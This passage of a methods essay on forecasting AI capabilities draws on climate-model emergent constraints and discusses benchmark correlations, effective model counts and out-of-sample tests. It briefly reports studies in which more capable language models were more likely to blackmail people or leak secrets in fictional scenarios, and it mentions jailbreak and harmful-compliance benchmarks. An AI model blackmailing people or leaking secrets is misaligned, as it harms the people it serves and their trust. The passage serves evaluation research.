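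Many of the 2,880 analyses are near-duplicates, so the 70 strong correlations expected by chance would come in clusters, and a forecaster might find none. But even with one analysis per benchmark, there is a 62% chance that at least one of 40 unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation that strong.

Fitting the curve involves further choices. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) divides fitting a scaling law into three decisions: the equation, the measure of error, and the algorithm used to find the best constants. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, tests four measures of error and four algorithms, which allow 16 combinations for the same equation and data. Another survey, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), reports that the algorithm's starting point can also change the result dramatically.

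The choice of language models can create a correlation where there is no real relationship. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared several tests of AI agents' safety. One, R-Judge, has a language model read records of what agents did and decide which were unsafe. Another, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent carries out. Across the first seven language models, those better at recognizing harmless records tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. About a quarter of random picks of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about how often this would happen with seven models if the two scores were unrelated.

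The choice of metric matters just as much. On R-Judge, the headline metric correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a language model correctly labeled harmless correlated at only 0.16. The headline metric is also flawed, because a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 language models that gave valid answers.

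### How often do downstream scaling laws hold?

A downstream scaling law predicts a language model's score on a task from its pretraining loss. In the simplest version, plotting scores against a transformed loss, such as its exponential, gives a straight line. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that this worked for 18 of 46 tasks (39%) from an earlier study. On the other 28, scores changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, rose suddenly or got worse as loss improved.

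That figure is probably too pessimistic for observational scaling laws. Lourie and colleagues count a sudden rise as a failure, even though an S-shaped curve can fit it. Some trends may also be missing because the language models being compared were too similar. Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project but did in another whose models covered a wider range of loss.

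The results also depend heavily on details of the set-up, which is more worrying for a forecaster. To compare language models trained on different text, researchers have to measure their loss on some common text, and there is no obvious right choice. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve faster when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the order reversed when they measured it on computer code.

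They also compared ten tasks that two research projects had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one project's scores followed a clean scaling law, while the other's changed direction as loss fell. The projects differed in model design, prompt wording and the number of answer choices, among other things. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may eventually make these laws reliable, but for now they advise researchers to check each one in their own setting.

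### Why zero is the wrong baseline

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which is what the researcher would believe if there were nothing to discover. In the climate tests above, the null hypothesis was that X and Y are unrelated. That is reasonable when X is a cloud pattern over one ocean and Y is the warming of the whole planet.

The assumption that two benchmarks are unrelated is almost always false for language models. Newer models trained with more compute do better at nearly everything, so two benchmarks correlate even if they have nothing else in common. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) reports an average correlation of 0.675 between capability benchmarks for chat models, with a standard deviation of 0.143. If those correlations roughly follow a bell curve, about two in five are above 0.7. With the study's 26 chat models, two unrelated benchmarks would have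 less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of correlating that strongly. A test against zero correlation would therefore correctly show that the benchmarks are related, but the forecaster would learn only that models that are better overall score higher on both.

Benchmark names are a poor guide to which benchmarks correlate. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and found that reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with one another. In one analysis, sharing a format was about twice as strong a predictor of correlation between two benchmarks as sharing a subject. Benchmarks that use an AI judge to mark free-form answers mostly formed their own group, so X and Y may correlate partly because the same kind of judge marked both.

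A new X is useful only if it improves on what a forecaster could already predict from the general capability factor, training compute or release date. Partial correlation is one way to check. It measures how closely X and Y still correlate after the researcher removes the part of each that a third quantity, Z, explains:

partial correlation = (r_XY − r_XZ · r_YZ) / √((1 − r_XZ²)(1 − r_YZ²))

In an invented example, Y is the score on a test of long research projects, Z is general capability, and their correlation is 0.85. A forecaster is considering two benchmarks as X.

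| Candidate for X | Correlation with Y | Correlation with general capability | Partial correlation with Y | Reduction in remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1% |
| Recovering from mistakes | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 11% |

For the science questions, the numerator is 0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.035 and the denominator is 0.23, which gives 0.15. General capability accounts for almost all of the 0.80 correlation. The test of recovering from mistakes has a weaker correlation with Y, but it is the better choice because it adds more information beyond general capability.

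Even this result would need more evidence. With 20 language models, a partial correlation of 0.45 or stronger appears by chance about 5% of the time. If the forecaster had tried 40 unrelated candidates, there would be an 89% chance that at least one showed a correlation that strong.

The forecaster should also calculate Z without X and Y, since otherwise Z contains part of what it is supposed to explain. If Z is a noisy measure of general capability, the formula removes too little of that capability's effect, and some of what remains looks like new information.

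Epoch AI's index does not meet this standard because it predicted recent time horizons no better than release date did. Observational scaling laws predicted better than training compute did, and their three principal components usually predicted better than the harder baseline of the first component alone.

### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Ren and colleagues applied this reasoning to benchmarks that are supposed to measure safety. They were concerned that a developer could train a larger language model and present its higher safety benchmark score as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They gave each model a capability score based on the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks, then correlated these scores with the models' scores on the safety benchmarks. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable chat models tended to get safer scores.

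| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | avoiding social stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful behavior in text adventures | −0.50 |
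| Sycophancy | not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

The researchers also compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a language model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, so it mostly measures accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20.

A benchmark can correlate strongly with general capability and still be relevant to safety. If more capable language models repeat fewer misconceptions, TruthfulQA is measuring a real improvement, but its score would add little to a forecast that already included general capability. A low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark useful, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

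Later studies found more varied correlations. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between language models' Chatbot Arena ratings and its safety score. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other, though the correlation was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior.

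Wang and colleagues used partial correlations, with a combination of two knowledge tests as Z. That combination correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks. After adjusting for it, they found no detectable link between success and any of the three safety benchmarks they could check. However, with about 20 language models, they could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.62, so they might have missed useful ones.

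One relationship did survive the adjustment. AgentHarm had a partial correlation of 0.72 with a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a language model's safety training. General capability can't explain this, because it barely correlated with the jailbreak scores on its own. But both tests measure whether a language model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation mainly shows that they give similar results. The 95% interval is also wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

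### Testing a relationship found by searching

A permutation test shuffles the data many times to see what chance alone would produce. The usual version, which shuffles the Y values among the language models, would be a mistake here because it also destroys the link between Y and general capability. Almost any X would then look significant. A better version keeps that link:

1. Predict Y from general capability, compute or release date, and keep the errors of the prediction.
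2. Shuffle the errors among the language models and add them back to the predictions. Leave the table of candidate X values alone, so that the benchmarks stay correlated with one another.
3. Repeat the entire search on the shuffled data, with every subset, curve shape, cut-off and metric, and record the strongest partial correlation.
4. Do this several thousand times, and take the real result seriously only if it beats at least 95% of the shuffled ones.

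Without the third step, the test compares the best of many attempts with a typical single attempt. Wang and colleagues shuffled errors this way 99,999 times, but they tested one relationship at a time instead of a whole search. Shuffling also treats every language model as independent, so the test needs a further correction when models are related.

Predictions registered in advance, such as Ruan and colleagues' published formulas, avoid most of these problems because there is no data to search yet. Wang and colleagues tried something similar after finding that more capable language models were more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and avoiding such behavior was −0.44 across 21 models. Before the final round of testing, they wrote down that the correlation across the enlarged set would be between −0.20 and +0.25, and that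 its interval would exclude −0.44. The correlation was −0.16 across 40 models, but its interval still included −0.44, so only part of the prediction was right. They call the analysis exploratory because their notes had no independent timestamp, although a public one would have been easy to get.

Forecasters should also report every relationship they tried, because a correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how many were tested. With ten language models, the chance of an accidental correlation beyond 0.7 is 1 in 41 for a single test, so someone who ran 40 tests should expect about one. The checklist for scaling-law papers in *(Mis)Fitting* includes which versions of each model were used, the metric, the measure of error, the algorithm and its starting point. A list of the alternatives that were tried and dropped would be just as useful. For example, a paper that presented only the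 18 regular tasks out of the 46 would have looked like strong evidence for downstream scaling laws.

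## How many independent models are there?

The calculations so far have mostly counted every model as a separate piece of evidence. But suppose a modelling group enters the same climate model twice, under two names. The scatter plot gains a point and the correlation looks better supported, but the duplicate adds no information. Closely related models are common in climate science and very common among language models. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate the effective sample size, which is the number of independent models that would carry as much information as the related models in the sample.

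### How climate models come to share code

A modern climate model has millions of lines of code, and most groups concentrate on the parts they know best and copy the rest. *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble* (Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell, 2015) found that more than a quarter of the CMIP5 climate models it studied used some version of a single atmosphere model. The Chinese model FIO-ESM has the same atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land code as the American CCSM4, plus a treatment of ocean surface waves. Groups also submit several versions of the same climate model, at different resolutions or with and without a carbon cycle.

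This ancestry is visible in the models' output. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped climate models by how similar their simulated temperature or rainfall was. Models were close together if they came from the same institution, used the same atmosphere code, or were successive versions of one model. *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) built a family tree for CMIP5 and found that most of its models were strongly tied to their predecessors. The CMIP5 models were not independent of each other or of the previous generation.

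In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) used publications and modelling centres' documentation to trace the code of 167 climate models back to its oldest ancestors, and found 14 families. (A summary in the magazine Eos gives 12.) The three largest families supplied about half of the entries in CMIP3 and CMIP5 and about 70% in CMIP6. These families grew partly because their code was public or widely licensed, so their size doesn't show that their code is the best.

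### Estimates of the effective number

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared the mistakes of 24 CMIP3 climate models. For each of 35 quantities, such as rainfall and wind, they mapped how far each simulation of the late twentieth century was from observations. They subtracted the error pattern that the climate models had in common, then correlated what was left for every pair. Their formula for the effective number uses the eigenvalues λ of the resulting table of correlations, but it is equivalent to

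M_eff = (Σλ)² / Σλ² = M² / (sum of all squared correlations in the table)

where M is the actual number. If the climate models are unrelated, only the M correlations of each one with itself remain, and M_eff equals M. If they are identical, all M² entries are 1, and so is M_eff.

Pennell and Reichler estimated that the 24 climate models were equivalent to about 7.5 independent ones, or 9 by a second method. A 25th model would have added 1 to 1.5% more information, compared with 4.2% if all were independent. Obviously related models explained little of this overlap. When Pennell and Reichler dropped six models that had a close relative in the set, the effective number rose by less than 10%.

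Other estimates are much higher. Sanderson and colleagues estimated that 36 CMIP5 climate models were equivalent to 15.5 or 22.5 independent models, depending on how close two models must be to count as similar, and Caldwell and colleagues treated 28 models as 24 independent ones. The estimates differ mostly because Sanderson and colleagues discount only unusually similar models, whereas Pennell and Reichler count every resemblance between error maps. Estimates also vary with the climate quantity used, and Pennell and Reichler's ranged from about 3 to about 15 for single quantities. An effective number calculated for rainfall may therefore be wrong for a constraint based on snow.

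### Weights for independence

The simplest remedy is to keep one climate model per centre, but this can discard distinct models and keep similar ones. The American centre GISS entered versions with two structurally different oceans, and the rule would discard one of them. It would also keep both Britain's HadGEM2 and Australia's ACCESS1.0, which share much of their code.

Sanderson and colleagues instead give each climate model a weight that depends on how many others resemble it. If d_ij is the distance between the simulated climates of models i and j, and D is the distance below which two models count as similar, then

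similarity: S_ij = exp(−(d_ij/D)²)

weight: w_i = 1 / (1 + Σ S_ij), summing over all the other models

Two identical climate models get a weight of 0.5 each, two that are a distance D apart get 0.73 each, and one far from all the others gets nearly 1. The sum of the weights is the effective number of models.

Weights like these suit an average, but for a relationship between X and Y, Sanderson and colleagues recommend removing closely related models altogether. Their procedure removes one model at a time and tends to keep the more accurate of a pair, because groups copy good models more often than bad ones. Removing the first ten of the 36 models hardly changed the effective number of models.

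Any method that infers relatedness from output can mistake two climate models for relatives when they are alike only because both are right. Sanderson and colleagues checked for this and found no climate model closer to the observations than would be expected by chance, so shared accuracy probably doesn't explain the clusters.

Kuma and colleagues avoid the problem by weighting models by code ancestry. Average climate sensitivity rose by 0.47 °C from CMIP5 to CMIP6, and their weighting reduced the rise to 0.06 °C. Much of the apparent increase may therefore have come from high-sensitivity model families having more entries. But the weighting also increased the difference between CMIP5 and CMIP6 in the heating effect of doubled carbon dioxide, from 114 to 186 milliwatts per square metre, so it is not clearly the right correction for every quantity.

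### Relatives that disagree

Models that share code can still give different results. The two largest families in Kuma and colleagues' analysis of CMIP6, with 17 and 14 members, had climate sensitivities spread widely and fairly evenly around the overall average. All six members of the British HadAM family were above that average. Even within the two widely spread families, members had some traits in common, such as the direction in which their cloud feedbacks tended to differ from the average.

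Defenders of emergent constraints can fairly argue that two climate models that share ocean code but represent clouds differently are nearly independent evidence about anything that depends on clouds. Williamson and colleagues add that models should share well-established physics, and that the concern is shared treatments of poorly understood processes. Related models distort a fitted line only if they have similar values of X and also fall on the same side of the line by similar amounts. Researchers can measure both similarities directly, and these are a better guide to the distortion than the percentage of code the models share.

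### How language models are related

Language models can be derived from one another in more ways than climate models can. In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on new data, so the new model starts with all of the original's learned parameters. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Merging combines the parameters of several models into one model. Even developers who start from scratch tend to copy successful architectures and train on much of the same text, often from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

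In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) reconstructed these relationships with a method from population genetics. They gave each language model the same 128 fragments of text, sampled 32 continuations of each, and compared the first four characters. Two models count as close if they often continue a fragment in the same way. The method needs no access to a model's parameters or training data, so it also works on closed models, though the results are less reliable when chat services add hidden text to prompts.

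Yax and colleagues applied it to 111 open and 45 closed language models. They correctly recovered the family tree of nine Mistral models, whose developers had disclosed their ancestry, from its five youngest members. When they used fragments of computer code instead of mathematical text, they got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place. Across all the models, most clustered by family, but OPT, Pythia and a small Falcon model were mixed together. These three came from different developers, but all were trained on versions of Common Crawl.

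The distances also predicted benchmark scores. Yax and colleagues fitted the relationship to all families but one, predicted the scores of the missing family, and repeated this for each family. Predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.68. Models from different families that produce similar text therefore tend to have similar scores. Shared training data might explain this, but so might capability, if strong language models continue mathematical text in similar ways whatever their origin.

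### Shared mistakes

Any two good language models give many of the same right answers, so matching wrong answers are better evidence of a connection between them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) looked for matching wrong answers in data from two public leaderboards that use multiple-choice questions.

| Leaderboard | Language models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
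|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two language models agreed about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 8 points more often if they had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often. On HELM, being from the same company added only 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

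Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a stricter measure. Two unrelated language models with 90% accuracy will both be right on about 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes strong models look related. Their measure corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

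The similarity measure is zero when two language models agree only as much as independent models of the same accuracy would. It uses the probability that each model gives to every possible answer, so two models that make different mistakes do not count as agreeing. Language models' mistakes became more similar as their capability increased. If that continues, the strongest models, which evaluators most want to forecast, will be the least independent.

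Some of this agreement has nothing to do with ancestry. Even unrelated models would share more wrong answers than random guessing predicts, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. And when the answer key is wrong, good language models will agree on the right answer and be marked as making the same mistake. Such cases make up a larger share of the recorded errors of stronger models, so part of the rise in agreement with capability could come from the tests.

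A model's family can also affect its score when a language model grades the answers. Goel and colleagues had language models judge free-form answers without an answer key. A Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, however, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the Qwen model's 41%. With such a judge, every Qwen model could end up above the line in a plot of Y against X.

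### The effective number of language models

These studies compare answers one question at a time, while a scaling law uses total scores. For totals, survey statisticians have a simple formula for data that come in groups. If n language models belong to families of m members each, and scores within a family have a correlation of r, then

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Averaging n independent scores divides their variance by n. Here each score is correlated with the m − 1 other scores from its family, which multiplies the variance of the average by the factor in the denominator. The effective number of language models is n when r is 0 and falls to the number of families when r is 1.

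Ruan and colleagues used 77 language models from 21 families for their observational scaling laws, an average of 3.67 models per family. With an assumed r of 0.8, the denominator is 1 + 2.67 × 0.8 = 3.13, so the 77 models are equivalent to about 25 independent models. Unequal family sizes would lower this number somewhat.

That figure applies to an average and to the height of a fitted line. For the line's slope, r becomes the product of two correlations between related models, one for their values of X and one for their distances from the line. The table assumes that these two correlations are equal.

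| Correlation between relatives | Effective number for an average | Effective number for a slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 77 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 46 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 28 |
| 1 | 21 | 21 |

The product of the two correlations matters because developers often release a family in very different sizes. Llama 2 7B and 70B are far apart in X, so even if both lie above the line by the same amount, they barely change its slope. With a correlation of 0.2 in X and 0.8 in distance from the line, the 77 models would provide about as much information about the slope as 54 independent ones. Twenty fine-tuned versions of one parent would provide much less information than their number suggests, because they are close together in X as well.

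Ruan and colleagues assume that a model's family affects only how efficiently compute becomes capability. If they are right, models in the same family miss the task line by unrelated amounts, and all 77 models count as independent. If a family were trained specifically for the harder task, its models would rise above the line together, and the effective number would be lower. The value of 0.8 is only an illustration, but anyone with the fitted errors could calculate the real one.

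Ties between families lower the effective number of independent models further. Code Llama, for instance, is Llama 2 with further training on code. If language models from different families have a correlation of s, the denominator becomes 1 + (m − 1)r + (n − m)s. With r at 0.8 and s at 0.1, the 77 models count as about 7 independent ones when estimating an average, and adding more families of the same kind cannot raise this above 10. A similarity shared equally by all families doesn't affect the slope, but it may hide an omission common to all of them.

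Observational scaling laws fit too well to be a product of chance, even if many of the models are related. At the usual 5% significance level, the correlation needed rises from 0.22 with 77 independent language models to 0.40 with 25, and the published fits are much stronger than that. Weaker findings are more vulnerable, such as a benchmark that seems to add something beyond general capability. With 20 independent language models, a partial correlation must reach about 0.46 to be significant. If some of the 20 are related and together they are equivalent to only 10 independent models, the threshold is about 0.67, and the benchmark's contribution might no longer be significant.

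### Tests that respect ancestry

The most direct test is to leave out a whole family and predict its scores from the rest, as Yax and colleagues did. The family should include descendants, because leaving out Mistral 7B removes little information if the data still contains OpenChat 3.5, which was built from it. The main tests of observational scaling laws and of Sloth were easier than this, because the fitting data included smaller models from the same families as many of the test models.

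A forecaster can also add a family-level effect to the task equation:

logit(Y) = β · S + α + u + e

Here u is a shift shared by all language models in a family, and e is each model's remaining error. If u and e have standard deviations τ and σ, the distances of two models in the same family from the line have a correlation of τ²/(τ² + σ²).

As an invented example, let τ be 0.4 and σ be 0.2, which makes that correlation 0.8. For a language model from a new family, the standard deviation of the prediction is √(0.16 + 0.04) = 0.45 logits, even if the line is known perfectly. A predicted score of 50% then has a one-standard-deviation range of 39 to 61%. If one sibling's score is already known, the forecaster can estimate part of u, and the range narrows to 43 to 57%. Sloth uses siblings in roughly this way to set each family's starting level, so tests that include a sibling's score understate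 its errors for an unfamiliar recipe. The problem is milder for Ruan and colleagues' method, because a single line with no family terms benefits less from siblings' scores.

The permutation test described earlier needs a similar change, because shuffling errors one language model at a time breaks up the families. The test can instead choose at random, for each family, whether to reverse the signs of all its errors.

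Biologists faced this problem long ago, because related species share traits inherited from common ancestors. Suppose 40 language models are fine-tuned versions of two parents, 20 from each, and one parent is better at both X and Y. A plot of X against Y will show two clouds and a strong correlation across all 40 models, even if X and Y are unrelated within each cloud. That correlation comes from the difference between the two parents, so it is evidence from one comparison rather than from 40 independent models.

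In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein proposed comparing differences between relatives instead. A researcher starts with the closest pairs and calculates how much the two relatives differ in X and in Y, then does the same for the estimated ancestors at each earlier split. Forty species give 39 differences. These are independent if traits drifted randomly along each branch and the researcher scales each difference by the branch lengths. In the example, 38 of the 39 would show no relationship, and the two-cloud correlation would disappear.

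Language models don't fit the method perfectly. Yax and colleagues point out that a language model's ancestors are often still in the sample, whereas biologists usually compare living species whose common ancestors are extinct. Merging and distillation can also give a language model several parents, so the family tree becomes a network. But the basic check is easy to run without a tree. If X predicts Y, a language model that scores higher than its sibling on X should usually score higher on Y too.

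### A law fitted in one family

A forecaster might study one model family thoroughly to avoid the problem of mixed ancestry, but the patterns found may not hold for other families. In climate science, Jackson, Hattab and Huerta (2014), in *(non) Emergent Constraints*, ran many versions of one atmosphere model, CAM3.1, with different parameter values. They looked for patterns in the simulated present-day climate that predicted how strongly each version responded to greenhouse gases. The patterns predicted the response of CAM3.1 versions very well but failed badly on the other climate models in the CMIP archive.

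Jackson and colleagues give two likely reasons. The features that controlled sensitivity in CAM3.1 were specific to that model, and changing its parameters produced a much narrower range of climates and responses than CMIP contains.

When a scaling law is fitted to one model family, the points often lie close to a smooth curve because the developer changed little except size and compute. For the same reason, they contain almost no information about other data, architectures or training methods. A developer forecasting a larger version of its own language model can accept this as long as these stay the same. An evaluator forecasting a competitor's language model needs data from many families, and would learn less from ten more sizes of Llama than from two or three models unrelated to those already in the data.

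## Do the relationships survive a new generation of models?

Data from many model families protect a forecaster from the peculiarities of one training recipe, but not from a change that affects every family at once. Climate scientists face such a change whenever modelling groups move to a new CMIP generation. Each move also provides an out-of-sample test, because the new models were not used to find or fit the relationship. The snow albedo feedback constraint has passed this test twice, but most others have done worse.

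### Eleven constraints on climate sensitivity

*Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5* (Schlund, Lauer and colleagues, 2020) tested 11 published constraints by recalculating each one with CMIP5 and then with CMIP6. Ten of them were based directly or indirectly on clouds. Researchers had proposed all 11 before the CMIP6 simulations were available, so nobody could have tuned them to the new data.

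The table gives four of the results. R² is the share of the variance in climate sensitivity that X explains, and the estimates have 66% ranges.

| X | R² in CMIP5 | R² in CMIP6 | Estimate from CMIP5 | Estimate from CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the brightness of low tropical clouds as the sea warms | 0.38 | 0.12 | 3.72 ± 0.59 °C | 4.32 ± 1.07 °C |
| Excess rainfall over the southeastern Pacific | 0.33 | below 0.01 | 3.87 ± 0.67 °C | 3.84 ± 1.09 °C |
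| Difference in cloud cover between the tropics and the southern midlatitudes | 0.38 | 0.18 | 3.74 ± 0.64 °C | 4.21 ± 1.04 °C |
| Seasonal response of low marine clouds to sea temperature | 0.05 | 0.62 | 3.35 ± 0.74 °C | 3.79 ± 0.67 °C |

The first three rows are typical. R² fell for 10 of the 11 constraints, and one relationship, based on humidity at different heights, changed direction. On average, the ranges became 51% wider and the best estimates rose by 12%.

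Eight of the 11 relationships were statistically significant in CMIP5 and five in CMIP6. Schlund and colleagues point out that five is still far more than chance would produce, so at least a few of the relationships have some skill. But only three were significant in both generations. Significance in CMIP5 was therefore a poor guide to significance in CMIP6, although 11 relationships, some of which overlap, are too few to quantify this.

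The relationships themselves weakened less than the 51% figure suggests. Sensitivity varies more across CMIP6 climate models, so the ranges would have widened even if every correlation had stayed the same. Dividing each range by √(1 − R²) roughly estimates its width without the constraint. By this calculation, the larger spread of the ensemble widened the ranges by about 40% across the 11 constraints, and weaker correlations widened them by only about a further 9%. Most of these constraints had never narrowed the forecast much. An R² of 0.38 removes about a fifth of the uncertainty, and an R² of 0.12 removes 6%.

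### Why they weakened

Schlund and colleagues think that some of the original relationships may have arisen by chance or may have rested on too few climate models. The marine cloud constraint in the last row shows how much the choice of models can matter. Its R² was 0.38 for 15 CMIP5 models from the original study. Adding 11 more reduced it to 0.05, so anyone judging the constraint on the full CMIP5 set would have discarded it, but in CMIP6 it rose to 0.62, the best result of all.

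Their main explanation is that the climate models had changed. A constraint that works through one process can narrow the estimate of climate sensitivity only while that process causes most of the disagreement among models. In CMIP3 and CMIP5, models disagreed about clouds mainly in the subtropics. In CMIP6, clouds over the Southern Ocean explain part of the high sensitivity of some models, and measurements of subtropical clouds provide little information about them.

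This also helps to explain the 12% rise. Average sensitivity increased from CMIP5 to CMIP6, but X did not change in a way that could explain the increase. The fitted lines therefore moved up, and the same measurement of the real Earth gave a higher estimate of sensitivity. If researchers had used the CMIP5 lines to predict the sensitivity of CMIP6 models, their predictions would have been too low on average.

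These results don't show that the CMIP6 estimates are better. The newer climate models include more processes, so the older relationships may have looked strong only because the models were too simple. But some of the high-sensitivity models seem to warm too fast. Schlund and colleagues recommend using each constraint on the process it measures, such as the response of low clouds, and treating that process as one contributor to climate sensitivity.

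### Winds and rainfall

A constraint can also lose its value because climate models improve. *Emergent Constraints on the Large-Scale Atmospheric Circulation and Regional Hydroclimate* (Simpson, McKinnon and colleagues, 2021) re-tested three constraints, with a different outcome for each.

One relationship concerns the winter jet stream of the Southern Hemisphere, a band of strong westerly wind that is projected to move towards the pole in most climate models. Models that place today's jet too close to the equator tend to project a larger shift. This relationship explained about 61% of the variance in the shift in CMIP5 and 25% in CMIP6, but the slope and intercept of the line agreed within their uncertainties. The share of variance fell because the newer models differed less in the jet's present position, while their projected shifts varied about as much as before. Simpson and colleagues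 also used the CMIP5 line to predict the shifts in CMIP6, and the predictions accounted for about 32% of the variance.

The constraint still changes the forecast. The jet shifts by 1.8° on average in the climate models, but by less than 0.5° in the constrained estimate, because the real jet is near the polar end of the simulated range. The 95% interval runs from roughly 3° towards the pole to more than 2° towards the equator, so even the direction is uncertain. Nobody has fully explained why the relationship exists.

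The second constraint links the size of atmospheric waves over the Pacific and North America to future changes in wind. The relationship still holds in the CMIP6 models, but they simulate the waves better than earlier models did, so measuring the waves no longer narrows the forecast much. The third constraint uses the effect of El Niño on California's rainfall to predict how that rainfall will change, but this relationship does not hold in CMIP6.

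Other rainfall constraints have a similar record. Of four that researchers re-tested, only one was robust in both generations. It links how extreme tropical rain responds to natural temperature swings with how it responds to long-term warming, and the correlation was 0.75 in CMIP5 and 0.73 in CMIP6. The correlation for a constraint on the Indian summer monsoon fell from 0.56 to 0.03.

### Constraints from recent warming

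Constraints based on how fast the Earth has warmed since the 1970s have lasted better. They are usually used to estimate the transient climate response, the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year for about 70 years. Schlund and colleagues cite work by Tokarska and others, who applied one of these constraints to CMIP5 and CMIP6 and got similar results.

Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, updated this kind of constraint with temperatures up to 2024. Their X is the warming ΔT between 1975–1985 and 2014–2024, averaged over each period to reduce the effect of single hot years. A simple energy-balance theory predicts the form of the relationship:

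transient climate response = s · ΔT + η

Here s is the heating effect of doubled carbon dioxide divided by the increase in heating over the observed period, and η is an intercept that allows for bias. Across the 31 CMIP6 models listed, the two quantities have a correlation of about 0.73.

Boardman and colleagues estimate a response of 1.81 °C, with a 90% interval of 1.28 to 2.33 °C. Six of the 31 climate models lie above that interval and none lies below it. The estimate was 1.76 °C with data ending in 2019, so the record heat of 2023 and 2024 hardly changed it. Two studies from 2020 estimated 1.60 and 1.68 °C, and Boardman and colleagues attribute most of the difference from their result to revised temperature records.

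Recent warming reflects the sum of all the feedbacks. If modellers add a cloud process that makes their climate model more sensitive, the simulated warming since 1975 will usually be larger too, so X and Y rise together and the model stays near the line. If X instead measures only one kind of cloud, a change to some other process can raise Y without changing X, which moves the model off the line.

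The disadvantage is that a model can match past warming because its errors cancel out. Particles from burning fuel cool the planet, but scientists have found it hard to measure by how much. A climate model with strong cooling and high sensitivity can reproduce the same past warming as one with weak cooling and low sensitivity, but their projections will diverge as the air gets cleaner. The geographical pattern of ocean warming could also weaken the link between past and future warming.

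### Judging constraints by their predictions

Nowack and Watson-Parris want researchers to judge every constraint by both its physical explanation and its out-of-sample skill, which is how machine-learning researchers judge a predictor. They argue that a present-day X is usually linked only indirectly to a century-long Y, and that one or two simple quantities may be too crude to capture why climate models differ.

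Their own method starts inside each climate model instead of comparing models:

1. Choose several conditions that plausibly control the quantity of interest. For clouds, these could be sea temperature and the stability of the air.
2. Use the simulated past of one climate model to learn how clouds respond to those conditions from month to month, and check the result on years left out of the fit.
3. Give this learned function the same model's future conditions, and check whether it predicts the model's future clouds.
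4. Repeat for the whole ensemble. If the predictions are good, learn the same kind of function from real observations and apply it to the simulated future conditions.

The third step is possible because anyone who runs a climate model can see the future it simulates. When the method was applied to clouds, the predicted and simulated cloud feedbacks had a correlation of 0.87. The fit also uses hundreds of months of data from each climate model, whereas an emergent constraint uses one data point per model. But some uncertainty remains, because the future conditions still come from climate models that disagree. The third step also cannot reveal an omission that every climate model shares.

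AI forecasters can run a more direct test. They can write down a formula, wait for new language models, and measure both X and Y. A useful score compares the formula with a simpler forecast, such as a trend over time:

skill = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the formula) / (sum of squared errors of the simpler forecast)

A perfect formula scores 1, one that only matches the simpler forecast scores 0, and one that does worse than the simpler forecast gets a negative score. The score depends on which language models the test includes, and models from a new generation are the most informative.

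### What counts as a new generation in AI?

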